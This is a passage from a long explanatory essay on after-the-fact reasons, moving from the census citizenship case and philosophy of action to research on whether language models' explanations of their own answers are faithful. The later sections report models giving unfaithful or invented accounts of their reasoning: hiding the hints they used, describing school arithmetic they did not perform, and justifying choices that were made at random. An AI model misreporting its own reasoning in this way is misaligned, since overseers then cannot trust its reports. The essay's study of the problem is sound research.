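| March 2018: Ross announces the decision and gives the request as his reason | Published memorandum |

The added pages show that Ross wanted the question before the Justice Department asked for the data, although the last two rows alone suggest that one department asked and the other agreed. Ross's director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The first two offices he tried have no responsibility for the Voting Rights Act. When they declined, he asked whether Ross could go ahead without any request. Commerce staff suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the letter in which the Justice Department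 asked Commerce for the data.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the explanation seemed "contrived", and the Court sent the decision back to Ross's department. It also held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence Ross had. Four justices agreed with Roberts on that point and the other four agreed with him that the explanation was contrived, so he was the only one in both majorities. A reason can be good and well supported without being the one that led to the decision, as with the corrupt minister and her sugar tax.

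### How the judges could tell

Roberts accepted much of what Ross had done, because officials may take office already wanting a policy, look for allies in other agencies, and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. They may also have political motives that they do not mention. Roberts objected that Ross had given only one reason, and it did not appear to have affected the decision.

Three kinds of evidence pointed that way. Ross had started work on the question before anyone mentioned the Voting Rights Act. His staff had sought requests from offices that would have wanted the data for other purposes, so they were committed to the question but not to a particular reason for it. After sending its letter, the Justice Department turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data. That refusal may be the most useful kind of evidence in other cases, because people who need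 something for a purpose are normally interested in a cheaper way to get it.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, replied that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any policy can easily allege a hidden motive, and that judges should presume officials act properly. Justice Samuel Alito went further and denied that judges could ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons" (quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*).

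Thomas was right that a late reason can still matter. Ross might have come to believe in the Voting Rights argument by March 2018, and might have dropped the question if the Justice Department had refused to request it. But his staff had already looked into adding it without a request, which makes this less likely.

The judges rejected the official reason for the question, but no court established why Ross wanted it. The trial judge found that his reasons were unknown but unrelated to the Voting Rights Act. Ross never testified, because the Supreme Court had put his deposition on hold. NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* reports that a House committee voted to hold Ross and the Attorney General in contempt for withholding documents, and that the challengers told the Court they had new evidence. It came from the files of Thomas Hofeller, a Republican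 expert on drawing electoral districts, who had concluded in 2015 that data from such a question could help Republicans. The government denied that his work had influenced the decision.

Whether the Voting Rights argument was a prior reason or a rationalization also depends on the date of the decision. The argument came before the memorandum of March 2018 but after early 2017, when Ross seems to have made up his mind. Courts normally work from the formal date.

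### Writing for the file

The census case shows officials fairly precisely what to avoid. Another secretary with the same aim could telephone other departments instead of emailing them, find a willing one before anyone writes anything down, and make sure it accepts the Census Bureau's offer of a meeting. A judge would then see none of the three kinds of evidence. AI agents that work through logged messages would have fewer chances to do this, but people could still talk without leaving a record.

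Officials also choose which documents from the time of the decision go into the record, since the agency compiles it after someone has sued. Without Ross's second memorandum, the challengers might never have got the other 12,000 pages. Roberts wrote that it is rare, and should be, for judges to see such an extensive record when they review this kind of decision.

Ross's department could in principle have adopted the question again for a new reason, as the securities commission had done with its order in the 1940s. But it had little time before the forms were due at the printer, and in July 2019 President Trump gave up on adding the question.

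Requiring officials to write down a reason before they act does some good, even when they resent it. Ross had to ask the Census Bureau for its analysis, which let its staff put their objections in the file, where the challengers found them. Some officials presumably start writing the memorandum, find they have nothing convincing to say, and drop the plan, though such cases leave no lawsuit to study. The requirement hurts officials who had a good reason but explained it badly. They can lose to challengers who have no better argument, while an official who never believed the stated reason can win by preparing the file carefully.

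## Can a reason found afterwards be the true one?

In the census case, Justice Alito argued that courts have no power to ask whether an official's stated reasons were his "real reasons". Some philosophers and sociologists have raised a more basic doubt about whether real reasons exist at all apart from the explanations people give. If they don't, the chief executive who said the depot closed to cut costs could not have been wrong about the reason, though the explanation may have been unconvincing.

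### The reason that caused the act

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, an essay on the history of this debate, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes. In their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of the kneeling. One of their arguments was that a reason redescribes the act, in this case as the start of a proposal. If explaining an act only means fitting it into a pattern people recognize, a plausible story composed afterwards might explain it as well as any other.

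The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in a 1963 article, later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed that a reason makes sense of an act, and analysed the reason as a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. But someone with two reasons to vacuum early may act on only one of them, so Davidson argued that an attitude and a belief explain an act only if they caused it. He claimed only that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative explanation of the word "because", not that he had ruled out every one.

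If Davidson is right, an explanation can make perfect sense of an act and still be false, and the person giving it may not know that. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles to save him pain but also wants him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which motive led to the act. He also noticed that when people explain themselves afterwards, what they present as *the* reason was often only one of many considerations at the time. Such an account exaggerates a real reason, which is a milder fault than inventing one.

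One objection was that causes involve general laws, and no law tells us what people with a given reason will do. Davidson answered that anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. An inquiry into the depot would therefore have to show that expense led this firm to close it, not that firms generally close expensive depots, so most of the evidence would have to come from the case itself.

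Davidson also pointed out that a reason explains an act only under some descriptions. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all one act; wanting light explains why he turned on the light but not why he alerted the prowler. In the same way, the personnel department's reason for freezing recruitment was not a reason for closing the depot.

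### Motives as answers to a challenge

In 1940, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as words that people use when someone questions their conduct, and he thought each setting has its own accepted vocabulary of them. A company can say it acted to save money, while a monastery would probably give a different reason. According to *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991), later sociologists cited Mills to justify studying people's talk about motives instead of the motives themselves, though he had been more interested in the vocabularies.

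Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, focused on how people explain "untoward" behaviour, and divided these explanations into excuses and justifications. People who offer an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, while people who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. The depot's chief executive would have been making an excuse by saying that the landlord forced the firm out. By saying "We closed it to cut costs", the chief executive offered a justification, and so claimed responsibility for something nobody had decided to do. This explanation was attractive because costs had fallen. If they had risen, the chief executive would probably have mentioned the landlord.

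Poulson (2017) quotes a definition of an account as a device people use "whenever an action is subject to a valuative inquiry". By this definition, people mostly give accounts of actions that somebody has questioned. Anyone who collects stated reasons will therefore find many for surprising or unpopular decisions and few for ordinary ones.

This approach explains why a person offers a particular motive to a particular audience. It conflicts with Davidson's only if motives are taken to be nothing more than such offers. A driver who says "I braked because a child ran out" is excusing herself, but a child may well have run out. People also usually stop accepting an excuse when they learn that it was false, which would be odd if they had never taken it as a report of anything.

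Mills saw that words can have effects before an act. People considering an act may ask themselves what they could say if challenged, and give up the idea if they have no acceptable answer, so the available vocabulary helps produce their conduct. He also allowed that a motive people adopt during an act can strengthen it. Suppose the depot firm is offered a new lease the following year and refuses it because of the savings. Saving money is then a true explanation of why the depot stayed closed, but not of why it closed. Investigators who ask only "why is there no depot?" may easily be told about the savings and record them as the reason for the closure.

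### Reasons as patterns in behaviour

Davidson's theory suits a person who has a wish and a belief at a particular moment, but it is harder to apply where nobody can find such a moment. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion that does not require one. He held that beliefs and desires are real when attributing them gives reliable predictions that would be very hard to make otherwise. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will protect its queen, without any knowledge of its circuits. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance".

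In his 1991 article "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett compared beliefs to a pattern of black and white bars in an image speckled with random dots. Describing the image as bars with listed exceptions takes fewer words than listing every dot. Dennett thought the possibility of a shorter description was enough to make the pattern real, even though it does not fit the image perfectly.

Suppose that over ten years a retailer with no written policy on closures has shut 11 of the 12 shops whose sales fell below a certain level, and none of the others. An outsider who assumes the firm wants to get rid of weak shops will probably predict the next closure. By Dennett's criterion, the outsider has found a reason the firm really has, even though nobody had stated it. But it is possible that nobody at the firm weighed that reason, since the landlords may have been entitled to end leases when sales were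 poor.

The criterion works much less well for a single event. The depot closed once, and a wish to save money fits the closure about as well as a wish to leave the town or to punish the staff. Dennett accepted that two attributions can sometimes fit all of an agent's behaviour equally well, and thought that no further fact then determines which is right. For the depot there usually are further facts, because the three departments left dates and messages that only some of these explanations fit.

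### Three directors and two reasons

A board complicates this, because its members can reach one decision for different reasons. Suppose the depot firm had put the closure to a board of three. All of them agree that the depot should close if it loses money (P) or if its lease is bad (Q), and should otherwise stay open.

| | P: it loses money | Q: the lease is bad | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
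| Director 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Director 3 | No | No | No |
| Result | Rejected 2 to 1 | Rejected 2 to 1 | Passed 2 to 1 |

The board can vote to close the depot even though each director is consistent and a majority rejects each of the only two grounds for doing so. The pattern comes from work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, repeats their example of three judges who must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither, so they grant the retrial by two votes to one.

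A year later, somebody explains the closure by saying, "The board closed the depot because it was losing money." This explanation has some basis, because Director 1 did weigh the losses beforehand, and the motion would have failed 2 to 1 if Director 1 had not believed the depot was losing money. The losses were therefore a prior reason and part of the operative cause. But the explanation is false as a statement of what the board thought, because two of the three directors believed the depot was not losing money. The same goes for the lease.

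A company secretary who combined the two supporters' speeches might write that the depot was losing money and had a bad lease. That would read well in the annual report, although no director believed both claims. The secretary could truthfully write that a majority thought at least one of the two grounds applied, but the board would have no answer if a reader asked which. A complete account has to include the votes and each supporter's reason.

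If the chair instead asks for votes on the reasons first and applies the agreed rule to the results, P fails, Q fails, and the depot stays open. The directors' beliefs haven't changed, but the order of voting has reversed their decision. This time the board can explain that it kept the depot because the depot was making money and the lease was acceptable. Only director 3 believes both of those things, and the other two think the depot should have closed.

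Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it cannot count on doing both. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for linked questions like these, no procedure can accept whatever consistent views the members hold, count every member equally, treat every question alike and always give the group complete and consistent views.

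How often a board faces this problem depends on how its members' opinions are distributed. If each of three directors were equally likely to accept or reject each reason, independently, 6 of the 64 possible combinations (about 9 percent) would produce the pattern in the table. Real directors read the same papers and influence one another, so the calculation shows only that the pattern need not be rare.

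### Reasons that a procedure makes

Pettit mentions another way out, in which the group keeps its conclusion and changes its mind about one of the premises. A board that has voted to close the depot, and has rejected the complaint about the lease, can restore consistency by accepting that the depot loses money. It could also keep its view of the finances and accept that the lease is bad. A board that passed either resolution at its next meeting would acquire its reason after its decision. If it then claimed to have had that reason when it voted, it would be misdescribing its own past, even though director 1 had believed all along that the depot was losing money.

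The votes may also take place months apart. Pettit thinks groups will run into the dilemma more often in this form, because sooner or later a new question will depend on earlier decisions. Suppose the board had found in January that the depot was profitable and in March that the lease was fair, and then voted in May to close it. Even if each director had voted honestly every time, an investigator who had studied the census case would wrongly suspect a hidden motive. When the reasons do not support an act, inferring concealment is much safer if one person decided than if a majority did.

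Voting on the reasons first does not guarantee honest reasons either. Director 1 wants the depot closed, can see that a sincere vote will keep it open, and may vote that the lease is bad without believing it. The board then adopts the lease as its official reason by 2 to 1, and the depot closes because of a view that only director 2 holds. If director 1 admitted this ten years later, the admission would correct the misleading minutes.

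In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could let citizens of the District of Columbia sue citizens of a state in federal court. The Constitution mentions suits between citizens of different states. Three justices held that the District was not a state but that Congress could open the courts to its citizens anyway. Two held that the District counted as a state for this purpose and rejected the first argument. The four dissenters rejected both. The first argument therefore lost 6 to 3 and the second 7 to 2, but the law survived 5 to 4. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes a legal scholar's comment that this remains the law "without a clear explanation of why".

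Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that courts can accept such results because the judges publish their separate reasons. In one Canadian case, *R. v. Parranto*, nine judges issued four opinions, three of which reached the winning result. Readers of such a judgment can see which reasons each judge accepted. A company board usually approves a single minute that leaves out the directors' separate reasons. Anyone who later looks for the board's reason cannot find it in the minute, and it may never have existed.

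In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group whose procedures keep its views consistent is an agent with attitudes of its own. The board that votes on reasons first is a small example. It also meets Davidson's condition, because its votes on P and Q produced the decision to keep the depot.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests whether later judges treat the U.S. Supreme Court as a single rational mind. If they did, they should give its majority rulings no more weight than the supporting arguments that only a minority of justices backed. The researchers used an AI model to classify later courts' citations of 14 split decisions as positive, negative or neutral. Leaving out ties, the majority ruling was cited more favorably than the leading opinion's argument in 9 of 12 cases, and more favorably than the concurring opinion's argument in 11 of 13. The paper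 concludes that later judges see only the views of individual members.

The study covers only fourteen cases, and a combined test of both comparisons fell short of the usual standard of significance. It also examines a court that votes on outcomes, while List and Pettit's argument is strongest for groups that vote on reasons. The study therefore weakens the general claim that groups have minds more than it weakens the claim that some procedures give groups reasons. An investigator has to find out which procedure a group used before asking what its reason was.

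### Did Weick think nothing was there beforehand?

Some of Weick's readers take him to mean that no earlier reason exists that could make a later account true. His 1979 remark that it is nonsense to call a construction right or wrong encourages this reading. His 1988 article on crises supports a weaker claim, that actions "often construct the reasons for their occurrence as they unfold". The word "often" allows for reasons that came first. Weick adds that people's actions are always a little ahead of their understanding of them. But a woman who sells her house to be near her mother has a reason for selling, even if she does not yet understand what the move will do to her life.

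Other passages in the article imply earlier thought. Weick says that when people judge an action appropriate they are partly trying "to validate earlier reasoning", so that reasoning must already have taken place. His explorer learns what he is exploring only by exploring it, but still sets out with a preconception. This may be no more than a belief that things will make sense in the end, which would explain why he sets out but not why he takes one route rather than another.

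Weick grants that a plant's equipment is real, and he describes enactment as leaving a "material and symbolic record of action", a phrase he takes from Smircich and Stubbart. The environment people produce by acting includes both the private cause map in the actor's head and a public side that others can usually see. An operator may be convinced that a sticking gauge explains the incident, but an engineer can open the tank and check.

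The date on a lease stays the same however people interpret it. This counts against the strong reading, though a defender could answer that the record means nothing until somebody interprets it. Weick does say that objects are inconsequential until people act on them and work them into an explanation afterwards. He is committed to the view that the significance of a closure comes later, and that some reasons do too, but he gives no method for deciding which reasons.

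### Telling discovery from invention

The date of an account affects how much evidence survives, but doesn't determine whether the account is true. In Nisbett and Wilson's detergent experiment, the participants gave mistaken explanations almost immediately. The psychologists' better explanation came later and named a cause that no participant had considered. Vaughan's account of the shuttle engineers' reasoning came ten years after the Challenger launch, and the engineers' documents support it.

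The most useful question is whether the act would have differed without the supposed reason. Nisbett and Wilson could answer it by comparing two groups of people. An investigator of the depot would need a similar comparison, such as another of the firm's sites that also lost its lease but was cheap to run. If that site drifted into closure in the same way, the depot would probably have closed even without high costs.

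This test can reject a true reason when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a board closes a depot because of its losses, a week before a flood that would have closed it anyway. The depot would have closed without the losses, but the losses are still why the board acted. Researchers can avoid this mistake by tracing who raised the losses, who heard about them and what those people did next.

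Tracing also catches the opposite mistake. In one of his later essays, Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man for that reason. Something similar could happen at the depot if an analyst's memo recommending closure leaked, the drivers took other jobs, and the firm gave up the site because nobody was left to run it.

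| How the depot closed | Did anyone weigh its costs beforehand? | Would it have stayed open if it had been cheap to run? | Is "we closed it to cut costs" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three departments followed their own rules | No | No | No |
| The same, with a memo nobody read | Yes | No | No, though a document seems to support it |
| Software blocked hiring at expensive sites | No | Yes | Partly, since cost was a cause but nobody's reason for closing |
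| A leaked memo drove the staff away | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody closed it in order to save money |
| The chief executive secretly arranged it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows have the same answers in the middle columns, so an investigator who got both answers right would still have to follow the steps to tell the rows apart.

An investigator can also test an explanation by asking whether the speaker would have given it even if the real reason had been different. The chief executive found the saving in the accounts a year after the closure. If the firm had left the site to escape a strike, the accounts might have shown the same saving, and the chief executive might have given the same answer. An explanation inferred from results may be right, but only by luck, as it partly was in the software case. It helps to ask speakers whether they are relying on memory, on papers from the time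 or on how things turned out.

A true reason should also have left other signs. If the firm closed the depot to save money, somebody probably compared its costs with those of other sites and would have been interested in a cheaper way to run it. The Justice Department showed no such interest when the Census Bureau offered a cheaper way to get the data it had requested. Dennett's criterion, whether attributing a motive predicts behavior, is useful here if the investigator looks only at conduct from before the explanation. Once the chief executive had told the board that the firm closes depots to cut costs, and had proposed closing two more, the wish to cut costs did predict what the firm would do, whether or not it was the reason for the first closure.

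Davidson thought that people normally know their own reasons without consulting evidence, though they can be wrong. A chief executive who speaks for three departments does not know their reasons in this way, and needs evidence as much as any outsider does. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes a 2014 passage in which Pettit says that spokespersons speak "with the authority to dictate what the group intends". That is plausible for plans, such as the proposal to close two more depots, but the authority does not extend to the first depot, where the departments had already acted.

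## Do AI systems make up their reasons after the fact?

A language model that explains its own answer could be like a person giving their own reasons, or like the depot's chief executive, who needed evidence about what three departments had done. The model produced the answer, but it may have no better access than an outsider to how it did so.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and software then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that in a standard model, the text so far fully determines the internal state used to compute these scores. So if the model has a reason for an answer, that reason is either in the text or in something the model computes from the text.

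### What the explaining model has to go on

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and it recommends the second. The model may have written out its reasoning before naming a supplier, or it may have named one at once and explained only when the clerk asked why, later in the same session. Or an auditor may find the log a month later, give it to a fresh copy of the model, and ask that copy to explain the recommendation.

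| Explanation | When the model writes it | What it can draw on | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, also called chain of thought | Before the answer | The clerk's request | Thinking aloud |
| Same-session explanation | After the answer, while the session is open | The request, the answer, any reasoning text, and the internal activity that goes with them | A manager stopped on the way out of the meeting |
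| Log reader's explanation | Later, in a new session | Whatever the log contains | A successor who has only the file |

The text a model receives determines its state, so a later copy that received exactly the original text would be in the same state as the original was, regardless of the delay. This differs from the human case, because nobody can put a retired manager back into the state of mind they had in a meeting. But an auditor will probably add new instructions around the log or have only a summary of it, and the copy will then be in a different state.

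In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects the model's underlying computation, from its plausibility, meaning how coherent and understandable people find it. If the model recommended the second supplier because that name came last in the request, but wrote that the second supplier's boxes are stronger, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, even if the boxes really were stronger.

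### Planting a cause

Researchers need to know what caused an answer to check an explanation of it, so many of them supply the cause themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the word pair "ocean-moon". In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always listed first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models followed this bias toward the first option, and their reasoning text could leave it out.

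In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They planted hints about the answer in the questions. When the models used a hint, they usually did not mention it in their reasoning.

Tests like these cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint, used or not, would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. In its example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The word changed the answer, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. If the answer had stayed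 the same, a faithful explanation would have left the word out.

The measure is the correlation, across many questions, between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the word changes 40 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention it in 30 of those 40 cases and in 10 of the other 60. The correlation is then about 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that always or never mentions the word scores zero.

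Planted hints are also becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such hints influence newer models less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. Finding few unfaithful explanations might then mean only that the hints no longer influence the models.

### Reasoning text that starts from the answer

An AI model writes its reasoning before its answer, but it can settle on the answer before writing either, like the warehouse manager who filled in an approval form for a building she already wanted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes examples that researchers found by tracing the internal activity of a Claude model. When the model had to work out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful, and the researchers could see it representing the intermediate step,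 the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that left no trace the researchers could find. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

Reasoning text can still be very informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three open models (models whose internals anyone can download) answer questions about short passages. Another model then predicted how each of them would answer a different question about the same passage. Reading an explanation written after the original answer raised the predicting model's share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while reading reasoning text written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points.

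Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning text to predict the other models' answers. The text from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama in particular, so the results don't show that reasons given beforehand are five times as faithful. One of their examples suggests where the shared benefit came from. A reasoning text noted that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and anyone who reads that can guess that a competent model will decline to say when the office was founded. The remaining six points or so are better evidence that the text reflects how Llama itself works.

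### When someone asks afterwards

Claude's account of its own arithmetic is a well-known case of an invented explanation. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. In Mills's terms, the model explained itself using an accepted vocabulary.

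A pupil might well have wanted that explanation, since the school method does give 95, but it was not how the model got there.

Shkolnikov asked two open models to report a choice they had not made. He showed them ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained identical text, so each model was in the same state in every run, and no run could hold a choice that another lacked. When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten. In a comparison game, he wrote into the text beforehand that the secret choice was number 8. The models then gave that number about 99.9 percent of the probability, which shows that they could report a choice when there was one.

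Shkolnikov then had the software pick an option at random and left that option in the text. The models stuck to it in about 99 percent of cases, and their explanations justified it. When he had supplied both a choice and a reason for it in advance, the explanations gave his reason. So models that could report a prior reason also made up reasons for a random choice. The clerk's case is less extreme, because facts about the two suppliers may have affected the recommendation. But if the two were nearly tied and chance decided between them, the clerk would probably get a confident argument for whichever supplier was picked.

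Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a case in which part of the explanation was true and part was invented. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model correctly answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced reply, he added a pattern associated with bread to its internal activity. This time the model said it had meant the word and explained why bread had come to mind.

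Adding the pattern after the forced reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer about its intention depended on its earlier internal state, which in that sense served as something like a memory. But bread had "come to mind" because of Lindsey's intervention, and the model's explanation was made up. The model then withdrew this explanation as bizarre, but in another example it confidently gave an invented reason that was plausible.

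Self-critical explanations can look more trustworthy than they are. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to identify which answer a teenager had written, told them the truth, and asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. For example, it admitted that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Yet in fresh sessions it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its guess.

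The evidence does not quite support this. If DeepSeek V4 relied on stereotypes more than the other models did, its explanation was right, and it would not carry the lesson into a new session anyway. The better objection is that the model wrote the explanation after learning the correct answer, when an outsider could have reached the same diagnosis.

### Acting on the stated reason

If a model says it rejected an option because some information was missing, researchers can test that reason by adding the information. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked six open models questions such as which of several films had the director who died later. Each model chose one option, then named another it had ruled out and said what that option's description lacked. In one case, Llama rejected a film because its description did not mention the director's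 death. When Rastogi added a sentence that did, Llama switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place did not change Llama's choice.

The study's overall results were mixed. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the fact that the model called missing was already in the description. With three of the models and four options per question, cases where only the requested fact changed the model's choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only an irrelevant sentence did. This difference did not hold up with three other models or with six options. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than when he added it to one it had not mentioned. Some of the effect of a stated reason may therefore come from drawing attention to an option.

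*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had models edit the texts themselves. A model first judged, for example, whether a film review was positive. It was then asked to change the review as little as possible to reverse its own judgement, and it judged the edited version. If the judgement reversed, the model had identified something in the review that affected its judgement.

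Larger models did this much better. Across ten models, the rate of successful reversals rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In one variant, the researchers first asked the model to identify the key evidence for its judgement. Its edits then became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked, but they reversed the judgement less often. Asking for a rationale made the edits look more reasonable to people but reflect the model's actual judgement less accurately.

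### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence in favour of self-explanations. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

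A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then chose a second real patient from the same data who differed from the first in at most two features, such as age. Five other models predicted the first model's answer about the second patient, once from its first answer alone and once from that answer and the explanation. If the explanation gave age as the deciding factor and the second patient was much younger, a predictor could predict that the answer would change.

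For all 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The predictors were often right without the explanation, which limited how much they could improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest possible gain. If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, a normalized gain of 30 percent. On this scale the models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 percent, which means that with the best explanations, predictors corrected about a third of their mistakes.

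Normalized gain varied widely around the average. It was 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle, like the Voting Rights Act in the census case, was respectable, but it did not govern the choice.

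Mayne and colleagues tested explanations written before the answer as well as after it, so their figures are not limited to reasons given afterwards. Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not the model is reporting on itself, so they also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanation and 31.7 percent with another's.

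### A later copy with only the log

The closest evidence on the auditor's fresh copy comes from the substitute explanations in that study. These were written from the question and the answer, without access to the internal activity that had produced the answer, and they provided roughly nine-tenths of the predictive value. An auditor who wants to know what the model tends to do may therefore lose little by asking a reader of the log. But the reader is making an informed guess about what a model of this kind would have considered, much as an experienced colleague might guess why a manager had chosen a supplier. The guess is least reliable when the model did something odd, which is when an auditor is most likely to ask.

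How much a log reader can do also depends on whether the log contains reasons as well as decisions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, borrowed a test from psychology. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI-written replies and then had to justify their choice. In 200 trials, the page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice in 91 percent of these trials, and many praised details that appeared only in the reply they had rejected.

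Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other reply. Nine almost always objected, and the rest accepted the false choice in 4 to 33 percent of cases. In a second version, the models had first given only their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted false choices significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still objected nearly every time. For some models, then, apparent knowledge of their own preference depended on being able to read a written reason for it.

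Kalyvas and colleagues found a smaller advantage for models that could still see their earlier judgement in the same dialogue. In 12 of 20 settings, these models were better at reversing that judgement than both models that started afresh and models that had to state a rationale first.

### When the same question gets different answers

All these tests compare a model's behavior in two situations, which is harder when its behavior varies within the same situation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers too often treat a single run as definitive. Identical requests can produce different answers and explanations. Removing a comma can change an answer, and so can asking for an explanation, so the request to explain may alter the decision being explained.

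Random variation between runs can mislead researchers who test whether a model's explanations are faithful. Suppose a model chooses answer A in 60 percent of runs. If a researcher adds a hint that has no effect and runs the model once with it and once without, the two answers will differ 48 percent of the time by chance. If a different hint raises the share of A from 60 to 80 percent, the two answers will differ only 44 percent of the time. A researcher who counted differences between single runs would conclude that the useless hint had more influence than the real one, and would mark explanations as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

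The usual remedy for random variation is to make the software always take the highest-scoring token, as Cheah and colleagues did. Rastogi did so too, and when he repeated 1,264 questions unchanged, the model made the same choice every time. This keeps random variation out of the test, but the model's users may be running it at a different setting. The alternative is to run each question many times. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models to find out how well a perfect predictor, one who always named the model's most frequent answer, could do. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would reach a normalized gain of 77.8 percent, compared with the 35.6 percent achieved with the model's explanations. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Random variation therefore accounts for part of the shortfall, but most of it comes from the explanations or from how the predictors interpreted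 them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt tests that delete a word to see whether the answer changes. A model may still call a review positive after someone removes every word of praise, because it relies on what it learned in training. They prefer to treat self-explanations as arguments that people can evaluate, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

### Training a model to mention what influenced it

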